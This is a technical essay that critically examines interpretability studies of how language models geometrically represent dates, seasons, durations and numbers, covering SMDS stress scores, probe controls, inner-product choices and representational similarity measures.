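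We can check the base of the logarithm with the discrete circle. For four seasons numbered 0 to 3, it requires neighbouring seasons to be 1 apart and opposite seasons to be 2 apart. No four points can meet these requirements, because spring and autumn would both have to lie halfway between winter and summer, yet be 2 apart from each other. The eigenvector step instead produces a square with sides of 1.41 and diagonals of 2, which has a stress of 0.057. This stress gives a score of 2.86 with natural logarithms and 1.24 with base 10. The published scores for this case range from 2.83 to 3.05, so the logarithms are natural.

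A score of 1 indicates almost no structure. A map that scatters dates in a bell-shaped, three-dimensional cloud unrelated to the calendar can score about 1.2 for the circle, 0.9 for the semicircle and 0.8 for the line, because many distances will be roughly right by accident if the cloud is the right size. This gives the circle a small advantage over the line, which matters when two shapes have similar scores.

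### Three vectors and four shapes

The main danger of fitting a linear map to labels is that the map has too much freedom. Three vectors are enough to show this. Let January be (1, 0, 0), May (1, 1, 0) and September (1, 1, 1), and write a general point as (p, q, r). Each row of the table is a linear map.

| Shape | Map | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in calendar order | q + r | 0 | 1 | 2 |
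| Line with May first | p − q + 2r | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two clusters, with May alone | q − r | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circle | (p − 1.5q, 0.866q − 1.732r) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.866) | (−0.5, −0.866) |

The same three vectors fit every shape perfectly. January's target determines the weight on p. May has one new coordinate, q, so we can choose its weight to put May wherever we like, and then do the same for September with r. This works for any targets because the vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

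The same holds for twelve months. Put their vectors in the rows of X and any twelve targets in the rows of T. The map

W = Tᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

sends every month exactly to its target, since WXᵀ = Tᵀ. It exists whenever XXᵀ has an inverse, which is the case exactly when the twelve vectors are linearly independent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, twelve measured vectors nearly always are. So there is a linear map that puts the months on a circle, another that puts them on a line, another that sorts them into four seasons, and one for each of the 20 million possible orders around a ring.

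The problem remains when SMDS is fitted to individual prompts instead of centroids. Tiblias and colleagues used at most 500 activations per model and task, each with at least 2,000 dimensions. Without the ridge penalty, SMDS could fit almost any shape perfectly to the prompts it was fitted on, even with random labels. A good fit on those prompts is therefore very weak evidence for a shape, which is why they compute stress on other prompts.

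### New prompts are not new months

A new prompt about August usually has an activation close to those of earlier August prompts. If a map has put August in the wrong place on a made-up circle, it will put the new prompt there too. Held-out prompts therefore test whether the activations identify the month reliably. To test the arrangement of the months, a researcher has to fit the map without any prompts about one month, then see where it puts them.

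Suppose each month's vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, so the vectors carry no information about the order of the months. We use least squares to fit a linear map from eleven of the vectors to their months' places on a circle, choosing the exact solution with the smallest weights. This map sends the twelfth month to the centre of the circle. If we add a real ring of radius 1 to the same vectors, in a plane perpendicular to all of them, and refit the map, the twelfth month lands in the correct direction, 83% of the way from the centre to its proper place. The other eleven months fit perfectly in both cases, so only the month left out shows whether the vectors contain a ring.

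The test on dates falls somewhere between these tests. Tiblias and colleagues describe splitting their prompts at random rather than holding out particular dates. If 500 prompts are spread evenly over the year and 90% are used for the fit, about 70% of the held-out prompts share a date with a prompt in the fit. The rest have dates that are missing from the fit, but the fit includes other days from the same months.

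Held-out dates are a weak test of SMDS if it was fitted on other dates from the same months. If a model had one vector per month, in no particular order, and the day of the month had no effect, SMDS could still put the months in calendar order around a circle. Every held-out date would then land within about half a month of its correct place, and the score would be about 4.5. That is better than the published scores for dates on a circle, which are between 1.9 and 2.9, so those scores alone cannot rule out this possibility. The rings that PCA found without labels are better evidence that the months are in order. Holding out whole months would test more directly what SMDS adds.

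### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Tiblias and colleagues checked whether SMDS produces structure that isn't in the data by shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis. In Llama 3.2 3B, the score fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for the season clusters and from 1.9 to 1.0 for the date circle. For times of day in Qwen 2.5 3B, the score fell by only 0.07, so the circle fitted to the real labels was hardly better than one fitted to shuffled labels.

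Shuffling the labels breaks every link between an activation and its label. A large drop in the probe's performance after shuffling is evidence that the activations contain information about the date, but it doesn't indicate which shape they form, because performance can drop this way whether they form a line, a circle or a set of clusters.

An older and stricter check is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a part-of-speech probe, the control task gives each word a random label and keeps it everywhere the word appears, so if "walk" is labelled an adjective once, it is an adjective throughout the data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that this control is needed because a probe can score well by learning that "walk" is usually a verb, without using any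 information about its role in the sentence. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

For months, the equivalent control is to give each month a random place on the circle and use that place in every prompt. If the month vectors are linearly independent and each month's prompts form a tight group, a linear probe will do about as well on this control as on the real calendar, even with new prompts, so its selectivity would be close to zero. Tiblias and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang, but they must have shuffled labels from prompt to prompt, because consistently renaming the four seasons would have left the clusters intact and the score at 5.5.

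Low selectivity does not prove that the representation lacks the structure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to extract parts of speech from a model. The method scored 74% on random labels, only 20 percentage points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random labels need not come from the probe alone. If activations identify each word clearly, a probe can learn any labels attached to the words. The same applies to months, so low selectivity does not settle whether their representations are ordered.

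A good control targets the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early steps worked more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the step. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same step. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarly, shuffling dates only within each season would show whether a fitted circle contains more than four clusters.

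### When rival shapes have similar scores

SMDS is mainly meant for comparing shapes, but their scores are often close together. With season labels in Llama 3.1 8B, six of the seven shapes scored between 5.98 and 6.42. The exception was the discrete circle, which has impossible distances. The six scores are close because there are only four label values and, as in the three-vector example, a linear map can put independent centroids almost anywhere.

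The results are more extreme with two labels. When the question was whether someone did something in a warm or a cold month, every shape except the circle got exactly the same score. Two points have no order, so two clusters fit any shape that keeps them apart. The circle scored 0, presumably because 0 and 1 mark the same point on it, so all the target distances are zero. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for features with two values.

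With dates as labels, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B were further apart, from 0.46 for clusters to 2.21 for the circle. "Clusters" now means a separate cluster for each day of the year. Only four clusters can be equally far apart in three dimensions, so this shape could not have scored best. The date labels also don't group days into seasons, so a circle of days is never compared with four seasonal clusters on the same labels. The result therefore tells us little about whether the dates form seasonal clusters.

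To break ties, Tiblias and colleagues repeated a ten-way split of the data five times and ranked the shapes by score. They used a Friedman test to check whether the ranks differed at all, then a Nemenyi test to compare individual pairs. For most tasks, the top-ranked shape was not clearly better than the next three. They then drew 500 new samples from the same data with replacement, scored each fit on the prompts left out of its sample, and ran the tests again. This time, the top-ranked shape was significantly better than every other shape on all tasks except warm and cold months. The research group's software package, UKP Lab's *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, includes similar tests, with a warning that an average score does not show whether one shape is statistically better than another.

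The resampling shows that a ranking is stable for one set of prompts, but the differences between shapes can still be small. For dates in Llama 3.1 8B, the circle scored slightly better than the semicircle, at 2.21 against 2.04, which corresponds to a stress of 0.110 against 0.131. The 500 samples also overlap heavily, so treating them as separate experiments makes the result look more certain than it is.

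Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model could hold several valid arrangements at once. The co-occurrence theory gives one reason to expect this. In that theory, the months form a loop that bends through many dimensions, and different projections of this loop can approximate a circle, a line or a few groups. A high score for one of these shapes therefore does not rule out the others.

The choice of examples can also affect which shape fits best. Representations of intervals such as days, weeks, months and years fitted a logarithmic line best, but the intervals in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically. Tiblias and colleagues say this could have produced the result.

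### Distances depend on the inner product

All these distances also depend on the choice of inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and determines lengths and angles. The conventional rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which treats every direction alike.

Other rules give different pictures. If the months are evenly spaced on a unit circle and we shrink the axis through April and October to a tenth of its length, January and July stay 2.00 apart, but the distance between April and October falls from 2.00 to 0.20. February is now closer to December (0.10) than to January (0.14). The circle has become a flat ellipse, but the months are still in calendar order and the loop still closes from December to January. Any linear change that can be undone preserves this order and closure, but it can change distances and even which months are nearest neighbours.

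Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes to the space leave them the same. Any reversible linear change preserves the number of dimensions that a set of points spans. Angles and the leading PCA directions stay the same only if the change rotates, shifts or uniformly rescales the whole space, and even uniform rescaling changes distances. Stretching one direction can therefore move a ring out of the first two principal components while leaving the ring intact.

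Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed choosing the inner product by its fit with meaning. They start from the last step of a language model, where the probability of each next token y depends on the inner product of a context vector λ and the token's own vector γ(y). Now replace γ(y) by A(γ(y) − γ₀) and λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and γ₀ any fixed vector. The new inner product is

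λᵀγ(y) − λᵀγ₀.

The second term is the same for every token, and the probabilities depend only on differences between tokens, so the predictions do not change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same fact to put both kinds of vector in one space. We therefore cannot determine from a model's predictions which lengths and angles are right for these vectors.

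Park and colleagues choose A so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and grammatical gender, have perpendicular directions. They call the result the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it by whitening the token vectors, which rescales them so they vary equally in every direction, and then applying the usual inner product.

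Perpendicular directions are weak evidence that the causal inner product is the right choice, because two random directions in 4,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, found the predicted right angles practically everywhere, including where they should not occur. The causal inner product is also defined for the vectors at a model's output, so it may not suit a ring of months in a middle layer.

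SMDS avoids this choice for the activations, but this limits what its score can show about their shape. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A, replacing W with WA⁻¹ gives exactly the same projection. A circle and a squeezed ellipse therefore get the same score, apart from the effect of the small ridge penalty. When a circle scores best, we can conclude only that some linear projection of the activations is close to a circle. The months may still be unevenly spaced in the model's own activation space.

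## Does the shape change with the question the model has to answer?

Tiblias and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question. Their prompts described three people and three dates, then ended with an unfinished sentence that required the model to identify who did something first, in a given season, or in a warm or cold month. The dates formed a circle when the question was who came first and clusters when it was about the season, and the researchers concluded that models adapt the arrangement to the task. The contrast appeared in every model they tested. However, the question, which came after the dates, cannot have changed how the models represent the dates themselves, and the clusters may come from a single word in the question.

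### The eight tasks

The experiment included eight kinds of question. For each, the label is a property of the person who is the right answer, such as the day of the year when that person took the bus.

| Task | Example of the final sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The first person that took a bus was | Day of the year |
| Season | The only person that mowed the lawn in fall is | One of four seasons |
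| Temperature | The only person that left for vacation in a cold month is | Warm or cold |
| Time of day | It is now 19:37. The last person who napped is | Time on the clock |
| Part of the day | The only person that goes for a walk in the morning is | One of four parts |
| Historical event | The oldest is | Date between 1900 and 2000 |
| Duration | The person whose workshop ends first is | Length of time |
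| Frequency | The person who waters the plants more often is | Interval between events |

Tiblias and colleagues mainly studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They repeated the analysis on the untuned versions and on the larger Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. For each model and task, they used SMDS to fit each candidate shape at every layer and at all three token positions (the date, the last prompt token and the answer), and kept the best layer.

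They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, up to 500 per task. This filter does little to exclude guessing, since a third of guesses will be right. They aimed for at least 500 correct answers, but some results must rest on far fewer. The untuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B answered about 1% of the 2,000 questions on historical events correctly, which leaves about 20 prompts each. The best shape was a discrete circle for Llama and a logarithmic line for Gemma, while it was a semicircle for every other model.

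### A circle for dates and clusters for seasons

The table shows the best shape for each of the three questions about dates in the tuned models, with its score (−log S, so higher is better) and the model's accuracy. The scores come from cross-validation and are a little higher than those from the 500 resamples. The published table does not include the token position, but its rankings match the plots for the last prompt token.

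| Model | Date | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Circle, 2.91 (93%) | Clusters, 6.05 (83%) | Log. semicircle, 6.22 (82%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Circle, 2.48 (39%) | Clusters, 6.63 (66%) | Clusters, 6.02 (49%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Circle, 2.50 (81%) | Clusters, 7.03 (74%) | Clusters, 6.53 (51%) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Circle, 3.27 (36%) | Clusters, 8.50 (26%) | Log. semicircle, 7.55 (25%) |
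| Gemma 2 2B | Circle, 2.97 (38%) | Clusters, 7.41 (29%) | Clusters, 7.21 (36%) |

All five models had a circle for dates and clusters for seasons. The untuned models had the same shapes, except that Llama 3.2 3B had a discrete circle for dates. These shapes also ranked first in the statistical tests on the resamples. The mixed results for temperature are not very informative, because two labels are too few to distinguish one shape from another.

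A model's representations can form a clear shape even when the model answers badly. Picking one of the three names at random would give 33% accuracy. Qwen was close to that on dates and below it on seasons, yet it had the highest score of the five models for its shape on both. The untuned version of Qwen answered 55% of the season questions correctly, twice as many as the tuned version, but their cluster scores were almost the same (8.44 untuned, 8.50 tuned).

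Some of the wrong answers may be due to ambiguous questions. In one example, the only person who mowed the lawn in fall did so on the 8th of December, and in another, the 16th of June counts as spring. Both are right if the seasons begin at the solstices and equinoxes. If they begin on the first of the month, as meteorologists count them, neither prompt has a right answer. The two definitions disagree for about a fifth of the year. Another prompt asks for the only person who returned from vacation in a warm month, and the choices are the 12th of February, the 21st of March and the 19th of October.

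### What the question cannot change

Tiblias and colleagues illustrate their finding with a story in which Alice was born on the 16th of May, Bob on the 10th of March and Charles on the 29th of June. It ends with either "The oldest is", "The only one born in summer is" or "The only one born in a cold month is".

All three dates come before the question, so causal masking keeps their activations the same whichever ending follows. Only the representations at later tokens can differ. For example, if the model stores the dates on a circle, reading the word "summer" afterward cannot rearrange those activations into clusters.

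The vector at the last prompt token, "is", starts with no information about birthdays. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, and the question can influence what it adds. The published measurements fit this order. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circle of dates fitted best at layer 3 for the date token and at layer 6 for the last prompt token. The shapes also fitted less well at later tokens than at the date token. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that later tokens collect more information from the context, which makes the shapes noisier.

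A comparison at the date token can still differ between tasks because the right answer changes. The relevant date is Bob's for "The oldest is" and Charles's for the question about summer. If the researchers record activations only at the right answer's date, they select different activations for each question, even though no single activation has changed.

The same reasoning applies to their geography test. They told the models where three people live and asked who lives closest to one of them. In all three models, a sphere fitted better at the last token of that person's city than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29 and the flat map 1.93. The city comes before the question, so the question about distance did not affect this result. The sphere reflects how the model represents cities in this kind of story.

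### The season is already in the question

The clusters may reflect the season named in the question, which would be a simpler explanation than a change in how the model arranges dates. Each prompt's label is the season of the correct person's date, and the question always names that season one token before the activation that the researchers measured. For example, the prompt that ends with "The only person that mowed the lawn in fall is" has the label "fall" because the right answer is the person with a date in fall.

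The representations of the last prompt token could therefore form four perfect clusters just by retaining some information about the previous word, without the model using any of the dates. The same problem affects the questions about temperature and parts of the day, which contain words such as "cold" and "morning".

Several results fit this explanation. In Llama 3.2 3B, the season clusters fitted best at layer 2 of 28, which is very early for a model to have compared three dates with a season. The clusters were just as clear in models that could not answer the question. In the tuned models, the three tasks whose questions name the label had scores of 6 or more, while the other five had scores below 4.

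These results do not prove that the clusters come from the season word. Tasks with two or four labels are also easier to fit, for the reasons in the previous section, and a model that does sort the dates by season might show the same pattern. The shuffled-label control cannot show where the clusters come from, because shuffling also breaks the link to the season word.

A better test would use a question that requires the season without naming it. For example, the prompt could end with "The first person to take a bus did so in the season of". If the last token's representations then clustered by season, the model would have had to infer the season from the dates.

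Researchers could also learn more from the existing prompts by scoring each question with both days of the year and seasons as labels. Tiblias and colleagues used days for one question and seasons for the other, so their scores of 2.5 for the circle and 7.0 for the clusters cannot be compared. If the season question makes the model group dates by season, two days in the same season should be harder to tell apart at the last token after that question than after a question about who was first.

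### Does the question need a circle?

Tiblias and colleagues attribute the circle to the task, arguing that the model needs a loop because dates repeat every year. But the question was who did something first, and the dates have no year. To answer it, a model has to treat January as the beginning and December as the end. A line would suit this question better because it puts those two months furthest apart, while a circle puts them next to each other.

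The question about the time of day does need a loop. In one prompt, three people watch a movie at 23:15, 11:45 and 7:15, and it is now 2:58. The model has to name the last person who watched one. The answer is the person who watched at 23:15, less than four hours earlier, even though that is the largest number. Yet the best shapes for this task scored only between 1.1 and 1.5 in the tuned models, and an unrelated cloud of points can score about 1.2 for the circle. In Qwen, the times formed a clear circle at their own tokens but no recognisable shape at the last prompt token.

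Tiblias and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing circle. The prompt contains both the time of the action and the current time, and their representations may interfere with each other, or the last prompt token may not hold the relevant information in this task. In either case, the models lacked a circle where the question needed one, though they had one where the question did not. We would expect this if the circle of dates is a default layout that the model copies to later tokens, rather than one it builds for the question.

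The choice of dates makes the circle at the last token harder to interpret. In both published examples of the date task, the three dates fall within a month of one another: August 31, September 27 and September 29 in one, and February 14, February 22 and March 1 in the other. Dates drawn at random from the whole year would do so only about 2% of the time, so the spacing was probably deliberate. With dates this close, an activation that reflected only the general time of year would fit the right answer's date quite well, even if the model had not worked out which of the three people was first.

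### Durations and frequencies

For durations and frequencies, a logarithmic line fitted best in all eight models, with scores of 2.7 to 3.4 for durations and 3.4 to 3.9 for frequencies. On such a line, the distance between two values depends on their ratio, so a day and a week are as far apart as a month and seven months.

The uneven spacing of the durations in the prompts may account for much of this result. Of the 38 durations on the published list, 22 are a month or less, and they would all lie in the first 2% of an ordinary line from one day to four years. The ordinary line therefore depends mostly on a few long durations, while the logarithmic line spreads the durations out.

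The wording may also favour the logarithmic line. Each duration ends with its unit (days, weeks, months or years), and these units are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If every duration on the list is equally likely, the unit alone accounts for about 79% of the variance on a logarithmic scale and 63% on an ordinary one. A model that recorded only the unit would therefore seem to compress time, even if it had no representation of length beyond those four words. Evenly spaced durations in a single unit, such as 10, 20 and 30 days, would be a better test.

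Tiblias and colleagues also used the duration prompts to look for two quantities at once. Each person in a prompt has a starting date and a duration, and the model has to work out who finishes first. Using both as labels, they found a plane with one axis that follows the duration and another that follows the starting date. This plane scored 2.2 to 2.6 in the three main models, compared with about 0.5 with shuffled labels.

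The finishing date is the sum of the two quantities, so a linear readout could obtain it from a diagonal direction in the plane. But the three models answered only 26% to 32% of these questions correctly, so there is little sign that they used the plane this way.

### Do clearer shapes go with better answers?

Tiblias and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.51 (p = 0.017) across the three tuned Llama models, but −0.03 across the three main models, only one of which is a Llama. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the shapes form in most models, but that some models fail to use them. Both correlations had already appeared in *Shape Happens* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper.

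The positive correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Its p-value implies 21 data points, or seven tasks for each of the three Llamas, presumably without the temperature task. They combine tasks with different kinds of labels. Seasons and parts of the day are among the easiest tasks and have high scores, but those scores may be due to their having four labels and to the wording of their questions.

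The correlation, recalculated from the final published table, is about 0.5 across all 21 points. It falls to about 0.1 without seasons and parts of the day, so most of it comes from the difference between these two tasks and the rest.

Comparing models within each task avoids this problem but leaves only three models. For dates and durations, the model with the better score was also more accurate in every pair. For historical events and parts of the day, the model with the better score was less accurate in every pair.

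### What noise can show

An intervention gives more direct evidence that a model uses the information in its activations. Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the activation at the end of the date in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. They changed the activation x to

x′ = x + W⁻¹ε,

where ε is a random vector in the space of the fitted shape and W⁻¹ translates it back into activation space. With a two-dimensional fit, the noise affects only 2 of the activation's 3,072 dimensions.

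Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, even with only two dimensions. Noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Tiblias and colleagues describe the two kinds of noise as equivalent but do not explain how they matched the sizes of the two. The matching matters because W⁻¹ can turn a small ε into a large change. Noise in all 3,072 dimensions lowered accuracy at smaller variances.

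The noise also disturbed the circle at the last prompt token, although some order remained. It had less effect when added in later layers, perhaps because other tokens had already received the information. Of the three tasks tested, the one about parts of the day was the least affected. A time such as 19:37 has separate tokens for the hour, the colon and the minutes. The noise changed only the minutes, and the hour is usually enough to distinguish morning from evening.

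This is good evidence that the model uses date information in the subspace that SMDS found, but not that it uses the circle. SMDS can fit a circle even to month vectors that are in no order. Noise in the fitted plane would still make August look more like other months, so the model would make more mistakes even if the months had no circular arrangement of their own.

Noise in a plane fitted to a scrambled calendar could have a similar effect. To test the shape itself, researchers would have to compare changes along the circle with changes of the same size that move off it.

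### Instructions and examples that come first

In all these prompts, the question comes after the dates. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, put the task before the text, where it can affect the text's activations.

The experiments ran the untuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 short sentences written by another language model. Each sentence had a sentiment, a topic and an intent, with five possible categories for each. The prompt contained either the sentence alone, an instruction listing the categories followed by the sentence, or up to 40 examples with their categories followed by the sentence.

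Kirsanov and colleagues measured how easily a linear readout could separate the categories, rather than which shape they formed. They projected the activations onto randomly chosen directions and checked whether a flat boundary could separate one category from all the others. The fewer directions this takes, the better the separation. Their measure, called manifold capacity, is

α = P / D*,

where P is the number of categories and D* is roughly the number of directions at which separation becomes likely. With five categories, a D* of 10 gives a capacity of 0.5 and a D* of 5 gives a capacity of 1.

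They first averaged the activations over the tokens of the sentence. Examples made the categories easier to separate in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12 in Llama, while instructions had little effect. Replacing the category names in the examples with letters, or swapping them so that joyful sentences were labeled "Anger", led to about the same improvement. Examples of a different task also helped, though less. Most of the improvement at this stage seems to come from having similar sentences in the context, and less from learning what the task is.

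At the last prompt token, both instructions and examples made the categories easier to separate, and examples had the larger effect. The result most relevant to the date experiment comes from testing how well the model separated the categories of one task when the prompt was for another. For example, adding more examples about topics improved the separation of sentiments in the early layers but worsened it in the late layers, where examples about sentiment improved it. As the model prepares its answer, it seems to lose some information about other tasks in favour of the one it has to do.

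This is stronger evidence that the task matters than the contrast between dates and seasons, because the labels stayed the same while the task changed. The prompts also did not reveal the right category, since every instruction listed all five. But manifold capacity does not depend on the order of the categories, so these results cannot show that a task turns a circle into clusters.

Kirsanov and colleagues also found that a model can have good separation and still answer poorly. With five examples, accuracy in the sentiment task ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which examples they chose, while the capacity at the last layer hardly changed. They attribute the failures to the model's final step, which turns the activation into a word and may not use the separation. Something similar may explain why Qwen answered poorly in the date experiment despite its clear shapes.

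They also trained short sequences of vectors to use in place of written instructions. These learned prompts gave better accuracy than the examples, but they left the sentence's representation in the early and middle layers almost unchanged. Most of their effect came in the late layers, where they reduced the separation for other tasks even more than the examples did.

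## Do different number tasks share one layout?

The date experiments compared tasks with different labels, days for one question and seasons for another. With numbers, researchers can keep the labels the same and change only the task, because 3 can be a count of apples, the result of a sum or an example of an odd number.

Two tasks can share a geometry in two senses. The distances between numbers may be the same in both tasks, or the numbers may vary along the same directions in activation space. If a model placed counts along one axis and sums along another, the distance from 1 to 9 could be the same in both tasks even though the axes point in different directions.

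### Three measures of similarity

Procrustes analysis compares distances. It takes two sets of points, X and Y, with one row per number, and finds the rotation R, scale s and shift t that bring X as close as possible to Y. The disparity is the mismatch that remains:

M² = min ‖sXR + 1tᵀ − Y‖².

Here 1 is a column of ones, which applies the same shift to every number. Researchers usually first centre both sets and scale them to the same total size, so that the disparity ranges from 0 (identical shapes) to 1.

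Subspace overlap compares directions. It runs PCA on task A, keeps the leading directions v₁ to vₖ, and calculates how much of task B's variance lies along them:

overlap = Σ Var(X_B vᵢ) / Var(X_B).

Canonical correlation is less sensitive to distances than Procrustes analysis. It finds a weighted sum of the activations in task A and another in task B that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) points out that invertible affine changes to either set of activations, including stretching, don't affect the result. A high score means that a linear map can convert one representation into the other, even if it changes the distances.

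The table shows how the measures differ. In task A, the numbers 1 to 4 lie in order around the corners of a square.

| Arrangement in task B | Procrustes disparity | Subspace overlap | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same square in a perpendicular plane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same plane, with the square stretched to ten times its width | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| The same square and plane, with 3 and 4 swapped | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

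### Nine numbers in different sentences

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, applied all three measures to the numbers 1 to 9. They wrote five sentences for each task, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity, "A number bigger than two is three" for comparison and "The number after two is three" for order. Other tasks included addition, multiplication, parity (odd or even) and primality. They tested GPT-2, BERT (another early language model), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and its mathematical variant, Qwen2.5-Math.

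They recorded the activation at the number itself, three quarters of the way through the layers. In most of their example sentences, the words that set the task come before the number and can therefore affect its activation. The questions in the date experiment came after the dates, so they couldn't affect the dates' activations.

Hu and colleagues found an average Procrustes disparity of about 0.010 across tasks, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math, subspace overlap was mostly below 0.2 and was highest, at 0.36 to 0.42, between the sentences about the next number and those about the previous one. Canonical correlations were typically 0.80 to 0.90, but lower for parity and primality. The researchers concluded that the model keeps the relations between numbers while moving them into a different subspace for each task, largely through linear maps.

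They also checked whether numbers further apart had less similar activations, as the idea of a mental number line predicts. This held across the tasks they tested, but they left out parity and primality because the numbers had a different structure in those tasks. So the claim of a stable number line does not cover the two tasks where the line was most likely to change.

### What the scores can show

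A disparity of 0.010 means little without the shuffled baseline. Nine points that are all equally far apart have the same shape in any order, so two such sets would match perfectly even after shuffling. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores, including Procrustes scores, make unrelated representations look similar when there are few points and many dimensions, so they recommend shuffling.

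The shuffled baseline is 8 to 27 times higher than the observed disparity, which is good evidence that the match depends on which number is which. But the baseline is also surprisingly low. For nine evenly spaced points on a straight line, the scaled disparity after shuffling is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the old and new positions. r² averages 1/8, so the disparity would average about 0.88. If the published values use the same scale, a straight number line makes up only part of the arrangement, and much of the distance between two numbers doesn't depend on which two they are.

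Some of the match is also expected, because the digit "3" starts from the same vector in every sentence and each layer only adds to it. Comparing digits with number words is a harder test because they start from different vectors. In the plots, digits and number words occupied separate regions but were ordered similarly within them.

The canonical correlations are harder to interpret. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that a measure that is unaffected by invertible linear transformations cannot meaningfully compare representations with more dimensions than data points. For example, with nine averages and eight components, every canonical correlation would be 1, even if the numbers were in no order.

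Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by using the separate activations from each sentence, presumably 45 per task, and keeping only enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance on average. But even two unrelated sets of 45 points have an average canonical correlation of about 0.44 with 11 components, 0.64 with 22 and 0.81 with 33. A score of 0.85 would therefore be well above chance with 11 components but close to it with 33. They reported a shuffled baseline only for Procrustes analysis.

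Using separate sentences creates a different problem for subspace overlap. The activations vary with the wording as well as the number, and the wording varies differently across five sentences about counting objects than across five about multiplication. This alone could make the overlap between tasks low. The overlap between two sets of sentences for the same task would be a useful baseline. The higher overlap between the next-number and previous-number tasks could come from a shared layout or from the wording, since the example sentences for those tasks are worded almost identically.

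### The angle between parity and magnitude

Hu and colleagues also measured angles within the parity and primality tasks in Qwen2.5-Math. The parity direction was 88.8 degrees from the magnitude direction, which they took as evidence that the model encodes the two independently. The primality direction was 68.8 degrees from the magnitude direction.

The choice of numbers can produce this contrast. The parity direction is the difference between the average activations for odd and even numbers, and the magnitude direction comes from a linear regression. Suppose w is the weight vector of a regression that predicts the number. Then

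w · (odd average − even average)

is the average prediction for odd numbers minus the average prediction for even numbers. From 1 to 9, the odd numbers average 5, and so do the even numbers. An accurate regression therefore makes this product nearly 0 and the angle nearly 90 degrees, however the model represents parity. The primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) average 4.25 and the composite numbers (4, 6, 8 and 9) average 6.75, so the primality direction should be tilted.

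The parity direction may also come from the sentences. For example, "The set of odd numbers includes three" names the category just before the number, as the date prompts named the season.

### A larger test with other words

The same researchers used stricter measures in a follow-up, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026). They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and five others that emphasised, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They then subtracted each word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in the others. A context that shifted every word by the same vector would leave the distances between words unchanged. But the main direction of these differences explained only 7% to 15% of their variance, so the shifts varied widely.

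Varied shifts do not prove that the distances changed, because a rotation can also move each point differently while preserving all distances. The follow-up found that different models have similar relations between words when they read the same kind of sentence. This does not show whether one model keeps the same relations when the sentence changes.

### Numbers as quantities and as strings

How a model compares two numbers can depend on whether it treats them as quantities or as strings of digits. As a quantity, 785 is closer to 791 than to 685, but as a string it is closer to 685 because only one digit differs.

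Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to predict the ratings from two distances. The numerical distance is essentially 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The Levenshtein edit distance is the number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other.

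Some prompts marked the numbers as integers, as in "int(785)", or as strings, as in "str(785)". The table gives the average share of variance in the ratings that each distance explains. The last column is the increase from adding edit distance to numerical distance.

| Label | Numerical distance | Edit distance | Both | Added by edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
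| Integer | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| String | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

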